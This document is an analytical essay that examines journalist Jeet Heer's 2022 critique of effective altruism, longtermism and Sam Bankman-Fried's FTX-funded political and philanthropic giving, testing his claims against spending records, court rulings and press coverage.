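# Jeet Heer on effective altruism and longtermism after the FTX collapse

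## Who is Jeet Heer, and how was effective altruism tied to FTX?

Jeet Heer is the national affairs correspondent of The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, and has hosted its podcast The Time of Monsters since May 2022. Before that he was a staff writer at The New Republic. He writes about party politics and culture, especially comics, and has edited several collections of comics criticism. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Heer attacked its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the centrist Democrats who had taken his money. He also attacked effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which Bankman-Fried belonged.

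Heer has written only a few paragraphs about effective altruism, and he wrote them as a political journalist covering a donor, not as a philosopher. They are easier to understand if the reader knows what effective altruists believe and how their movement came to depend on a crypto fortune.

### The ideas

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find "the best ways to help others" and put them into practice. The quoted phrase comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, as quoted in *Defective Altruism* (2022), a hostile Current Affairs essay published two months before FTX collapsed. EA differs from ordinary charity in its focus on comparison. An effective altruist with a thousand dollars to give compares how much good it would do in several places and sends it where it would do the most, even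 if that cause has no personal appeal. According to the same essay, donors had committed some $46 billion to EA causes, though most of that appeared to be pledges from a few billionaires.

William MacAskill of Oxford is the movement's best-known philosopher. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, the pledge organisation Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which together have moved over $200 million to effective charities.

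MacAskill is also the person most closely linked with *earning to give*, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. *Ineffective Altruism* (Malik, 2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill concedes that few people think of finance as an ethical career, but argues that by earning as much as possible and giving to the best causes "we can each save hundreds of lives". If a charity can prevent one death for $5,000, someone who gives it $50,000 a year for thirty years has paid to save 300 lives, more than most charity workers could hope to save directly.

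The argument also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. If an idealistic graduate turns down a job at a charity, the charity hires the next applicant, who may be nearly as good. If the graduate turns down a job at a bank, the next applicant will probably keep the salary rather than donate it. So the graduate may make more of a difference by going to the bank. The same reasoning can be used to answer the worry that banks do harm, since the next applicant would have done much the same harm. That answer has some force for a junior trader at a large firm, but not for a founder who takes customers' deposits, because nobody else would have committed that fraud in his place.

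The advice is to earn a lot in order to give it away, not to live lavishly. Malik notes that MacAskill claims to live on £26,000 a year and give away the rest. Heer calls the idea "giving by earning", though its usual name is "earning to give".

*Consequentialism* is the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, judges results by total well-being. Under a strict version, a lie or a theft is wrong only because of its consequences, though most consequentialists add that people who lie and steal for a good cause nearly always do more harm than good, so they should follow the ordinary rules. EA does not require consequentialism. Someone who thinks that promises and rights bind regardless of the results may still want a donation to do as much good as possible, and MacAskill has presented EA as open to such people. Still, consequentialists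 are common in the movement, and Bankman-Fried was one from early on. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in a passage Heer quotes in The Nation, mentions that Bankman-Fried was blogging about utilitarianism as a college student.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill set it out for a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, three months before FTX failed. He argues that future people count morally, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. Suppose ten trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth ten million lives in expectation, far more than any malaria programme could save. This is why longtermists worry about engineered pandemics and AI risk,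 the danger that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Much of the dispute over longtermism is about whether anyone can know such probabilities well enough to rely on these calculations.

An effective altruist need not be a longtermist, and many of the movement's donors give to global health or animal welfare. But Bankman-Fried's largest EA venture was longtermist.

### From MIT to bankruptcy

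In 2012 MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who cared about animal welfare and was considering work in that field. MacAskill argued for earning to give. Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and donated much of his pay. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency for its own account and drew some of its early staff and backers from EA circles. He founded FTX in 2019.

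An exchange such as FTX lets customers deposit money or coins and trade with one another, and it earns its money from fees. The deposits remain the customers' property. Alameda also traded on FTX, and Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, so customers relied on him to keep the companies' money separate.

FTX grew very fast, and at its height it was valued at $32 billion, according to The Nation's *Democrats and the Crypto Meltdown*. Estimates of Bankman-Fried's own fortune ran to about $24 billion, though much of it was paper wealth in FTX shares and tokens that FTX had issued. To effective altruists, his fortune still looked like a striking vindication of earning to give, because he had taken the advice as a student and become, at thirty, one of the movement's richest backers.

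In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to make grants to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

MacAskill advised the fund, and some of its money went to organisations he had founded or advised. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, lists $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and roughly $7 million for fellowships, prizes and the like at these and other bodies linked to MacAskill. These grants total about $36 million, more than a fifth of what the fund had committed by September. The ties between FTX and EA therefore went well beyond one donor's private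 beliefs, since the philosopher who had recommended earning to give was now helping to advise on how the earnings were spent. The overlap does not show that MacAskill steered the grants, because money for longtermist projects would be expected to go first to longtermist organisations, and there were not many.

FTX collapsed in less than two weeks. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTX's own token. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of the token, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all, and by 8 November, the day of the American midterm elections, it had stopped withdrawals. Heer, in The Nation, dates the damaging press reports and the cash shortage to the day after the vote, which is a few days late. On 10 November the Future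 Fund's team, including MacAskill, resigned together and warned publicly that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### The fraud and the courts

The money was missing because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of customer deposits to the trading firm Alameda and falsified records to hide the transfers, while telling customers, investors and regulators that the deposits were safe. An appeals court later wrote that he had spent customers' funds "on real estate, political contributions, and investments" (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

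A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, according to the *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*. He appealed, arguing in part that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back.

On 12 June 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this and upheld the conviction. It held that prosecutors did not need to prove he meant anyone to lose money. The court said customers were defrauded as soon as their money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). The ruling is about fraud law, not moral philosophy, but it bears on how to read the later repayments.

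By the summer of 2026, FTX's bankruptcy estate had announced cumulative payments of 105% on allowed customer claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). That percentage makes the outcome look better than it was for some customers, because the bankruptcy court valued each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022. A customer who had held bitcoin got back its dollar value on that day and missed the later rise. Some claims also remained in dispute.

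Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, found the request in the Justice Department's database in June 2026. On 10 September, he asked the Supreme Court to review both his conviction and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion, which he argues is an unconstitutional fine. The government's reply was due on 16 November. When EconoTimes checked the docket in late October, the court had set no date for deciding whether to take the case. In an interview at Lompoc federal prison on 20 October, Bankman-Fried still maintained his innocence and called the collapse "a run on the bank".

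### What Heer has published on the subject

Heer wrote about all this within days, before any charges or trial. His column, "The Democrats Have a Crypto Problem", is dated 18 November 2022 in The Nation's archive. The text fits that date, since Heer refers to an article that Yglesias published "on Thursday", which was the 17th that week. The column is mostly about the Democratic Party and discusses EA as the creed of the party's disgraced donor.

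A podcast episode with the writer David Klion followed twelve days later, and its published description names both effective altruism and longtermism. The other material is a tweet that Heer embedded in the column and several podcast episodes on related subjects. An episode guide to The Nation's *The Time of Monsters with Jeet Heer* gives most of the dates, and The Nation (2025) adds an episode on crypto and Congress.

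| Date | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2022 | Podcast with Jacob Silverman | Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Silicon Valley right |
| 17 November 2022 | Tweet | A photograph from an FTX conference, as a gift to right-wing populists |
| 18 November 2022 | Column, "The Democrats Have a Crypto Problem" | Bankman-Fried, centrist Democrats and EA |
| 30 November 2022 | Podcast with David Klion, "Democrats and the Crypto Meltdown" | FTX, EA, longtermism and plutocratic philanthropy |
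| 10 March 2024 | Podcast with Klion | The film *Dune: Part Two* |
| 8 December 2024 | Podcast with Klion | Yglesias and popularism, the advice that Democrats should stress popular positions and play down unpopular ones |
| 11 May 2025 | Podcast | Crypto and the reluctance of Congress to regulate it |

The two later episodes with Klion return to topics from their 2022 conversation, which covered Yglesias and Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, but the episode descriptions don't mention EA or longtermism. Heer may well have made other passing remarks on Twitter or on air, but the column of 18 November is really his only developed argument in writing.

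## What did Heer say about Bankman-Fried and the Democrats?

In his 18 November column in The Nation, Heer describes a conference that FTX organised in the Bahamas in April 2022, which Bill Clinton and Tony Blair attended. In the photographs, Clinton and Blair wear formal clothes, while Bankman-Fried wears shorts and a T-shirt. Heer takes the clothes as a sign of who needed whom: "The plutocrat was king; the politicians were courtiers."

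According to Heer, centrist Democrats wanted to regain control of their party, and Bankman-Fried, a young billionaire who favored technocratic fixes, suited them. They took his money and made him look respectable. When FTX failed, this let Republicans portray Democrats as corrupt, even though Heer thinks Republican politicians were more likely than Democrats to take crypto money.

Heer argues that crypto money hurts Democrats more than Republicans because of an "asymmetry of ideology". Republicans favour business, so a Republican who takes crypto money and opposes crypto rules is being consistent. Democrats at least claim to believe that capitalism needs restraint, so a Democrat who does the same looks hypocritical or corrupt. Heer's examples include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who recommended on television that people put some of their retirement savings into crypto. She also co-sponsored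 a bill that an FTX-backed lobbying group used in its campaign to move oversight of crypto from the Securities and Exchange Commission to a smaller, less well-funded agency.

The Nation's publisher, Katrina vanden Heuvel, repeated the hypocrisy argument in her own column. It's a fair charge against particular politicians, but hypocrisy is not the same as political cost. In April 2022 The Intercept (2022) described incentives that pointed the other way. Candidates who opposed crypto risked a flood of hostile spending and candidates who supported it could expect help, while no organised group of voters rewarded the opponents or punished the supporters. Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat with no record on the issue, sided with the industry during her primary, and two crypto super PACs spent about $1 million each on her behalf. (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums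 on a race but may not coordinate with the candidate.)

### Where the $40 million went

Heer writes that Bankman-Fried gave Democrats at least $40 million of his own money in the 2022 midterms. That is slightly above the published totals. In *Here Are The Democrats And Republicans Who Received Campaign Cash*, The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cites data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, for a total of nearly $39 million, 99.6% of it to the Democratic side. Vanden Heuvel says about $37 million. Heer also calls him the party's second-largest donor, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) gives the same ranking from OpenSecrets in *Politicians are regifting Sam Bankman-Fried’s donations*.

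But most of this money did not go to the party. By the end of June 2022, Bankman-Fried had put $23 million into Protect Our Future, a super PAC he largely funded, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). As of that July, the group had spent only in Democratic primaries, where Democrats run against each other. The five party committees and allied PACs that Heer lists received a little over $8 million in total, including $6 million for House Majority PAC, the House Democratic leadership's super PAC.

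The disclosed total may also leave out a lot. Moore reported for the news site Sludge that, after the collapse, Bankman-Fried said he had given Republicans as much as Democrats, through channels that hide the donor. He offered no details, and he is not a reliable source. His disclosed gifts to the right were small. The New Republic's *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried’s Long, Long, Long Money Trail* found $105,000 for a group supporting Katie Britt, then a Senate candidate in Alabama, and $50,000 for one supporting Senator John Boozman. His FTX colleague Ryan Salame openly gave Republicans far more, $13.4 million that year by Heer's later count.

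### Turner and Salinas

Heer's most specific accusation in the column is that Bankman-Fried worked closely with AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, to try to defeat two Democrats, Nina Turner and Andrea Salinas. He quotes, and appears to rely on, an NBC report that Bankman-Fried had joined with groups like AIPAC to support moderates. The spending records only partly support the accusation.

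Turner, who co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, lost two primaries to Shontel Brown in Ohio's 11th district. Brown won the first, a special election in August 2021, by six points. Bankman-Fried's PAC, Protect Our Future, did not exist yet. Democratic Majority for Israel (DMFI), a group with ties to AIPAC, spent just under $2 million on that race, according to The Intercept's *Progressives, “Massively Outgunned,” Ditched Nina Turner* (2022). Protect Our Future entered the rematch in the spring of 2022, when Brown was the incumbent and had Joe Biden's endorsement. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which draws on election filings, shows that the PAC spent $1,010,178 on the race, all of it to promote Brown. She won with 66% of the vote.

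Salinas, a state legislator, ran for a new seat in Oregon against Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who had long been active in effective altruism and campaigned on preventing pandemics. Heer never mentions Flynn, a strange omission, since this was the clearest case of EA money entering an election. Protect Our Future spent more than $11 million on the race and began attacking Salinas in the last days.

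| Committee | Ohio 11th, May 2022 (Brown beat Turner) | Oregon 6th, May 2022 (Salinas beat Flynn) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future (Bankman-Fried) | $1.01 million for Brown | $10.45 million for Flynn, $0.94 million against Salinas |
| United Democracy Project (AIPAC) | Over $280,000 in April, most of it against Turner | None listed |
| DMFI PAC | Over $1 million in April, about $312,000 of it against Turner | None listed |
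| House Majority PAC | – | $0.94 million for Flynn |
| BOLD PAC (Hispanic House Democrats) | – | $1.03 million for Salinas |

In Ohio, Bankman-Fried and AIPAC spent on the same side. They may have worked together or just preferred the same candidate, and spending reports don't show which. ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race* doesn't list AIPAC. The list looks incomplete, because Willamette Week (2022) counted three super PACs and more than $13 million behind Flynn, and ProPublica includes only two of the three. Still, Heer offers no evidence that AIPAC opposed Salinas, and the claim is probably wrong.

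The Oregon race supports Heer's suspicion of the party's leaders better than it supports his theory about AIPAC. House Majority PAC, which took $6 million from Bankman-Fried during the election cycle, spent nearly $1 million on Flynn, the candidate Bankman-Fried backed, in a contested primary. Flynn's rivals issued a joint statement asking where that money came from and what its source wanted in return.

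A month later, in a second column for The Nation, *The Crypto Scandal Is Also an Opportunity for the Left*, Heer called Bankman-Fried a financier of a "counterrevolution" by big donors against the Democratic Party's left. He cited a North Carolina primary that Jewish Currents had covered, in which AIPAC's super PAC spent over $2 million supporting Valerie Foushee and Bankman-Fried's spent about $1 million. Foushee beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had endorsed.

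Heer also says that Bankman-Fried's donations were "overwhelmingly geared toward defanging the left wing of the party", which is too strong. Protect Our Future spent about $963,000 on Maxwell Frost, a progressive in Florida, nearly as much as it spent on Brown. Heer mentions Frost but attributes the gift to a donor's habit of buying access everywhere. If he treats money for centrists as evidence of Bankman-Fried's ideology but explains money for progressives as cunning, no pattern of giving could count against his theory. Nearly half of the PAC's $24.2 million went into the Oregon race, and the simplest explanation is that Bankman-Fried wanted a fellow effective altruist in Congress. The PAC said it chose candidates for their commitment to pandemic prevention. Bankman-Fried may also have wanted friends in Congress when crypto bills came up, which would fit many of the same gifts.

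The link Heer draws between Bankman-Fried and popularism is even looser. He points out that Bankman-Fried had an affinity with Yglesias and the political consultant David Shor, and says that Bankman-Fried's work with AIPAC is unsurprising given these associations. The affinity was real, at least with Yglesias, who says he turned down Bankman-Fried's offer of a place at a proposed new publication. But popularism is advice on campaign messages, and no position on Israel or on who should regulate crypto exchanges follows from it.

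### The quarrel with Yglesias

In May 2022, a week after Flynn lost, Yglesias wrote the first of the two posts that Heer attacks. In *Understanding Effective Altruism's move into politics*, published in his newsletter Slow Boring, he argued that voters had mistaken an EA candidate for a crypto candidate. His evidence was that before going into crypto, Bankman-Fried had grown up with a consequentialist philosopher for a mother, given half his Jane Street salary to animal charities and worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yglesias concluded that "the cryptocurrency businesses just exist to finance effective altruism".

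Heer singles out Bankman-Fried's mother and calls the argument thin, since a professor of ethics can raise an unethical child. That is true, but when Bankman-Fried began giving matters more than who his parents are. Rich men often take up charity when they have a reputation to protect, and he was giving money away before he had one. Heer doesn't address this. He also omits Yglesias's caveat, which has held up well, that someone running a crypto exchange in order to save humanity "might actually be more ruthless in his lobbying practices" than someone who only wanted money.

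Heer says Yglesias's November Slow Boring post, *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, keeps trying to put a good spin on Bankman-Fried, though he grants that Yglesias admits Bankman-Fried may have harmed the causes he funded. But Yglesias concedes a lot in the post. He writes that Bankman-Fried betrayed his clients and left many of his causes worse off than if he had never funded them, and that people who had defended him, including Yglesias himself, should account for having done so.

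Yglesias also criticises Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, which Heer doesn't mention. Bankman-Fried thought a philanthropist should prefer a 10% chance of giving away $15 billion to a certain $1 billion, because the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. Yglesias accepts this reasoning for small donors. If a hundred people each choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a sure $1 million, charities can expect about $150 million instead of $100 million. But when one donor funds a whole field, a lost bet shuts down every project at once, and the extra billions do less good than the first. Yglesias faults EA's leaders for treating the idea as sound.

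Heer calls a passage by Yglesias about the 2020 election incoherent. Yglesias says that no one person is responsible for a political result, and then that without Bankman-Fried's money Trump might plausibly still be president. Heer asks how both can be true. They can, because a donation can be necessary to a result without being solely responsible for it. When a motion passes by 51 votes to 50, for example, each of the 51 votes was necessary even though none passed the motion alone.

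Heer replies to the claim that Bankman-Fried's money was necessary by pointing out that it was tiny beside the $14 billion that the 2020 election cost. FactCheck.org records a $5 million gift to a pro-Biden committee, about one dollar in every 2,800. But the $14 billion includes races for Congress and spending in states that were never in doubt, so it's the wrong comparison. Biden's victory depended on narrow margins in three states: Arizona (10,457 votes), Georgia (11,779) and Wisconsin (20,682). If Trump had carried all three, the electoral college would have tied, and the House, voting by state delegation, would probably have chosen him.

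Those margins add up to 42,918 votes, so the $5 million gift could have decided the election only if it gained Biden votes at a cost of about $117 or less per net vote, with all of the money going to those three states in the right proportions. If only a third of it reached them, each net vote would have to cost less than $39. Costs that low seem unlikely, because the committee spent its money on advertising in the last five weeks, when voters in swing states had already seen a great many ads. The $11 million Bankman-Fried spent on a House primary in Oregon, which his candidate lost, is another reason for doubt.

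Yglesias, however, puts the 2020 giving at "tens of millions", and Heer accepts the figure, though neither gives a source for it. At $20 million, the break-even price rises to about $466 a vote, which makes it easier to believe that the money elected Biden. Based on the documented $5 million, Heer was right to doubt that claim but wrong to call the argument incoherent.

Heer discussed Yglesias again in December 2024, after Trump had won a second term, in the podcast episode with Klion on popularism. According to the episode description in The Nation, critics see Yglesias as a "glib attention seeker" who finds clever ways to justify the status quo.

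### Was it all a front?

Heer's main evidence against Yglesias's portrait is an exchange of Twitter messages between Bankman-Fried and Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, on the night of 15 November 2022. Piper published screenshots the next day. Bankman-Fried told her that his calls for good regulation had been "just PR" and cursed regulators, saying they made everything worse. CoinDesk's *Bankman-Fried Praises Regulators* (2022) reported that within hours of publication he was tweeting sympathetically about how hard regulators' jobs are.

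Bankman-Fried was less clear about ethics. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and he agreed, adding that this was not all of it but was a lot. Heer takes this as an admission that Bankman-Fried was never a high-minded moralist. But Piper had been asking about his earlier statements that people should not do wrong even for a good cause. Bankman-Fried may have meant that he only pretended to respect ordinary moral rules, which is compatible with a sincere and ruthless wish to do good, or that he never cared about doing good at all. The messages fit either reading. Heer goes further than both when he writes that Bankman-Fried admitted the goal of his spending was to gain power to fight regulation. In the published messages, Bankman-Fried admits he was insincere about regulation but doesn't explain his donations.

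The messages came up again at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023. White reports in *The FTX trial, day eleven* that Bankman-Fried's lawyers called them off-the-cuff musings to a friend and asked Judge Kaplan to exclude them. (Vox said that he and Piper had barely been in direct contact before she interviewed him earlier in 2022.) Prosecutor Danielle Sassoon argued that Bankman-Fried was more likely to be telling the truth because he thought the conversation was private. Kaplan let the jury see the messages. They were useful evidence that Bankman-Fried had misled regulators and customers, but the jury didn't have to decide whether he cared about pandemics or animals.

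The law professor Michael Dorf thinks Bankman-Fried did care. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism*, written for Dorf on Law after the verdict, Dorf describes a real effective altruist who broke the law in his zeal to earn money to give away. Dorf calls lying and stealing a "feature" of the plan and says "the only bug was getting caught". As one example, he notes that Bankman-Fried seemed indifferent even to the family dog, yet became a vegan because he had reasoned that the pleasure of eating meat could not justify the suffering behind it. Dorf admits that his account of how Bankman-Fried came to his beliefs is speculative. He also treats EA as a doctrine on which the ends justify the means, which many effective altruists would reject. Yglesias notes that EA material stresses integrity.

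The early donations make Dorf's view more convincing than Heer's, at least for the years before FTX. Dorf's view is also more damaging to effective altruism, because if Bankman-Fried believed in its ideas, someone has to explain why they did not stop him, or whether they helped him justify the theft. If he was only pretending, his crimes are weak evidence against those ideas. Heer wants to claim both that Bankman-Fried's ethics were a front and that effective altruism itself is rotten, but the first claim takes away much of his evidence for the second.

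### Crypto money after FTX

In his December 2022 column, Heer hoped that the scandal would help the left turn Democrats against big donors. Crypto companies instead built a much larger political operation. In 2024, AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.87 million against Jamaal Bowman and $5.24 million against Cori Bush, two left-wing House Democrats who lost their primaries. Fairshake, the leading crypto super PAC, spent $2.08 million and $1.41 million against them a month or two later, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*. These races fit Heer's account of crypto and pro-Israel money combining against the left much better than the Oregon primary did. But a person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions told Semafor that the crypto groups were mostly "drafting off of" AIPAC, which suggests they were picking likely winners more than pursuing a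 shared ideology.

Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) found that Fairshake's Democratic arm, Protect Progress, had spent $15.8 million across nearly a dozen Democratic primaries by late May 2026, more than any other outside group in that year's House primaries. Nearly $5 million of it went towards unseating Al Green, a veteran Texas congressman. Heer argued in 2022 that crypto money carries a special penalty for Democrats, but if it does, the penalty has not been large enough to deter the donors.

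Heer returned to the subject in May 2025 in *How Crypto Corruption Took Over Washington* (Heer, 2025), an episode with the journalist Jacob Silverman. The episode description puts Trump's family crypto ventures first and calls members of Congress "of both parties" who are reluctant to regulate the industry almost as corrupt. It mostly drops the contrast between the parties around which Heer organised his 2022 column. The description also attributes crypto's rise to "tens of billions in campaign donations", which cannot be right, since Heer had put the cost of the entire 2020 election at $14 billion.

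## Does effective altruism assume that the rich know best?

Near the end of his November 2022 column in The Nation, Heer turns from Bankman-Fried's political giving to the philanthropy behind it. He writes that "the idea that the rich know best" underlies effective altruism, so that the people who make the most money get credit for having humanity's long-term interest at heart. He makes this case in a few short paragraphs, citing earning to give, a remark Bankman-Fried made about books, and a phrase about utilitarianism from the British Marxist historian Perry Anderson. Heer's summary of effective altruism follows Yglesias, and he names none of the movement's philosophers, not even MacAskill.

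The charge combines several complaints: that effective altruists admire rich people, that they let rich people decide which causes matter, and that they ignore the politics and history that made those people rich. These complaints need separate answers because any one of them could be true without the others.

### Earning to give and the admiration of wealth

Heer says effective altruism teaches that the best way to help the world is to become extremely rich, but that was never the advice for everyone. In 2015 MacAskill wrote that 80,000 Hours thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term.

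Earning to give also doesn't assume that high earners have good judgement. The argument works only if the banker hands over the money and relies on good evidence about where it will help most. MacAskill wanted to correct donors who trust their own instincts about charity.

John Quiggin, a left-wing Australian economist, defends this older and plainer version of EA in a 2023 post for the academic blog Crooked Timber. He argues that a well-paid professional who wants to help hungry people should work extra hours and donate the pay rather than volunteer at a soup kitchen. He adds in a footnote that this doesn't mean stealing money, buying an island in the Bahamas and giving away some of what was stolen. Quiggin does not support EA's later associations with cryptocurrency and longtermism. He has denounced Bitcoin for almost as long as it has existed, and he thinks longtermism is crazy.

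Quiggin's main point directly contradicts Heer's charge, because it implies that the poor usually know best. He says that poor people usually need money most, and that a poor family is in the best position to choose between food today, school fees and a sewing machine. He allows for exceptions, such as a husband who spends the money on himself, or a village well, which no single household can buy.

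Quiggin describes EA more favourably than its practice warrants. GiveWell, the charity evaluator closest to EA, uses cash transfers as a benchmark and mostly recommends programmes, such as malaria nets, that it thinks do several times more good per dollar. To make that comparison, its staff have to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life. They have drawn on a survey of poor households in Ghana and Kenya, but they make the final judgement. If this approach assumes that anyone knows best, it is the analysts. Heer could fairly have attacked that as technocracy, which he also dislikes in centrist Democrats, but that is a different complaint from the one he makes.

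MacAskill also didn't endorse every way of getting rich. In a 2017 article for 80,000 Hours, he and Benjamin Todd argued that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is nearly always a mistake. The rule is sensible, but it only helps if someone asks whether a particular job is harmful. Many people, including Quiggin, already thought crypto was bad for the public, but the movement's leaders embraced a crypto exchange anyway.

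Effective altruists' behaviour is better evidence for Heer than their doctrine. In August 2022, three months before the collapse, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute complained to The New Yorker that effective altruists now had to sit through three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried because he was so rich. She scoffed at the idea that a man who was "good at crypto" must understand public policy too. Timothy Noah quotes her in The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, which opens with a thought very close to Heer's, that tycoons tend to believe that if they know how to make billions, they know how to spend them. Heer, though, attributes that mistake to the movement's whole ethos. Cremer's complaint suggests that some effective altruists did make it, against their own principles.

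### Who chooses the causes?

A donor who defers to experts still chooses the experts and can stop paying them. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein base their criticism on this. They credit EA with improving charity, including through its support for unconditional cash transfers. But they argue that its insistence on evidence, which was supposed to restrain donors, left them in control and gave them new ways to justify "pet projects".

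The restraint works better in fields where trials can test a project. A randomised trial may show that a donor's favourite programme, such as one that hands out school uniforms, does little, and an effective altruist is then supposed to drop it. But no trial can show whether a grant made the year 2300 safer. A donor who likes such projects will hear arguments against them, but no result will settle the question, so his taste has more influence over what he funds. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund worked almost entirely in areas like this.

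The fund gave grants to EA's own institutions. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by the philosopher Alice Crary, puts the amount that went to organisations and programmes connected with MacAskill at about $36 million. These grants are weaker evidence for Heer's charge than they first appear, because Bankman-Fried was paying for work whose ideas he already shared, not forcing his own priorities on reluctant experts. The problem was that the same few people supplied the ideas, advised the donor and ran the organisations that received his money, so there was little chance that anyone would ask awkward questions about him.

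Crary accepts the usual complaint that longtermists enriched themselves by indulging their donors and not asking where the money came from. But she calls the complaint "desperately incomplete", because she thinks an uncritical attitude to existing institutions is part of the philosophy itself.

Some outsiders did turn the fund down. Financial Advisor reports that Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on poverty, disease and other global problems, received an offer of $7.5 million in July 2022 and declined it after due diligence checks. MITRE, another non-profit, declined $485,000 for research on bioweapon security. Refusing is much harder for an organisation whose whole field depends on one or two donors, as longtermism did.

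Táíwò and Stein favour "participatory funding", in which the people affected by a charity's work help control its money. This would answer Heer's objection well for cash transfers or a village clinic. It would do less for the causes that drew the most suspicion after FTX, because people who have not been born can't help decide how the money is spent. Someone else has to speak for them, as for farm animals, and the donor will probably choose who.

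Noah admits that none of this is unique to EA. The head of a prominent liberal think tank once told him that rich donors to left-leaning groups are no keener than rich conservatives to pay for research on reviving the labour movement. EA was unusual mainly in having so few large donors. Noah counts two, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### The gift to ProPublica

Heer gives one example of a bad cause. He writes that Bankman-Fried's family foundation gave $5 million for pandemic preparedness to ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, which then produced a report on the theory that the Covid-19 virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Critics, he says, widely denounced the report "as riddled with xenophobia and bad translations".

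ProPublica (2022) announced the grant on 28 February 2022. The $5 million, spread over three years, was to pay for a new team, including three reporters and an editor, to investigate Covid-19, biosecurity and readiness for future outbreaks. When Heer wrote, ProPublica had received $1.6 million of this. A month later it promised to return that money and ended its relationship with the foundation, which cancelled the remaining two payments, according to Axios' *ProPublica to return SBF funds* (2022). In November 2023 ProPublica agreed to pay the $1.6 million back to the FTX estate.

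Heer is referring to ProPublica's *A Secret Language of Chinese Officialdom*, published jointly with Vanity Fair on 28 October 2022. It followed a team working for Republicans on a US Senate committee, who had concluded that the pandemic more likely than not began with a research accident. The story relied heavily on Toy Reid, a State Department officer, and his reading of Communist Party dispatches from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Reid described the party's official style as almost a secret language. In one dispatch from November 2019, he saw signs that staff were responding to a safety breach.

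Heer is right that the story had a hostile reception. Michael Hiltzik called it a "train wreck" in *ProPublica and Vanity Fair are pushing the COVID lab-leak theory* (Los Angeles Times, 2022). In *On That ProPublica ‘Chinese Lab Leak’ Story*, James Fallows interviewed a longtime translator who rejected the idea that Mandarin has a secret version for officials. Max Tani reported in *ProPublica scrambles to check translation in COVID origin story* (2022) that ProPublica called in at least two translators only after publication.

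Later checks don't support a claim as strong as "riddled with bad translations." In an editor's note that Asia Times reprinted, ProPublica said it had asked three Chinese-language experts to translate the disputed passage without telling them about the Senate report. All three later called Reid's version plausible and the Chinese ambiguous, though two of them read the passage as a description of routine lab work. Critics had also found a very similar text from August 2019, which makes the passage weaker evidence of an emergency in November. ProPublica corrected two factual errors and stood by the story, but it was defending its own work, so its verdict on the whole story deserves less weight than the translators' answers.

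Heer implies, without offering evidence, that Bankman-Fried's money paid for the story. It may well have. The grant covered laboratory security, Fortune (2022) said its subject included the origins of Covid-19, and the two publications spent five months on the investigation after the first payment arrived. But ProPublica never mentions the story in its notices about the grant, and there is no sign that Bankman-Fried chose the story or its conclusion.

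At most, the gift shows that a donor chose a subject and journalists chose what to write about it. That is real influence, since ProPublica planned to hire a team to cover what the donor cared about. But ProPublica said it would continue the work with other money, so the subject was evidently not just Bankman-Fried's obsession. And one poor article would not make pandemic preparedness a bad cause.

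### Books, history and a phrase from 1964

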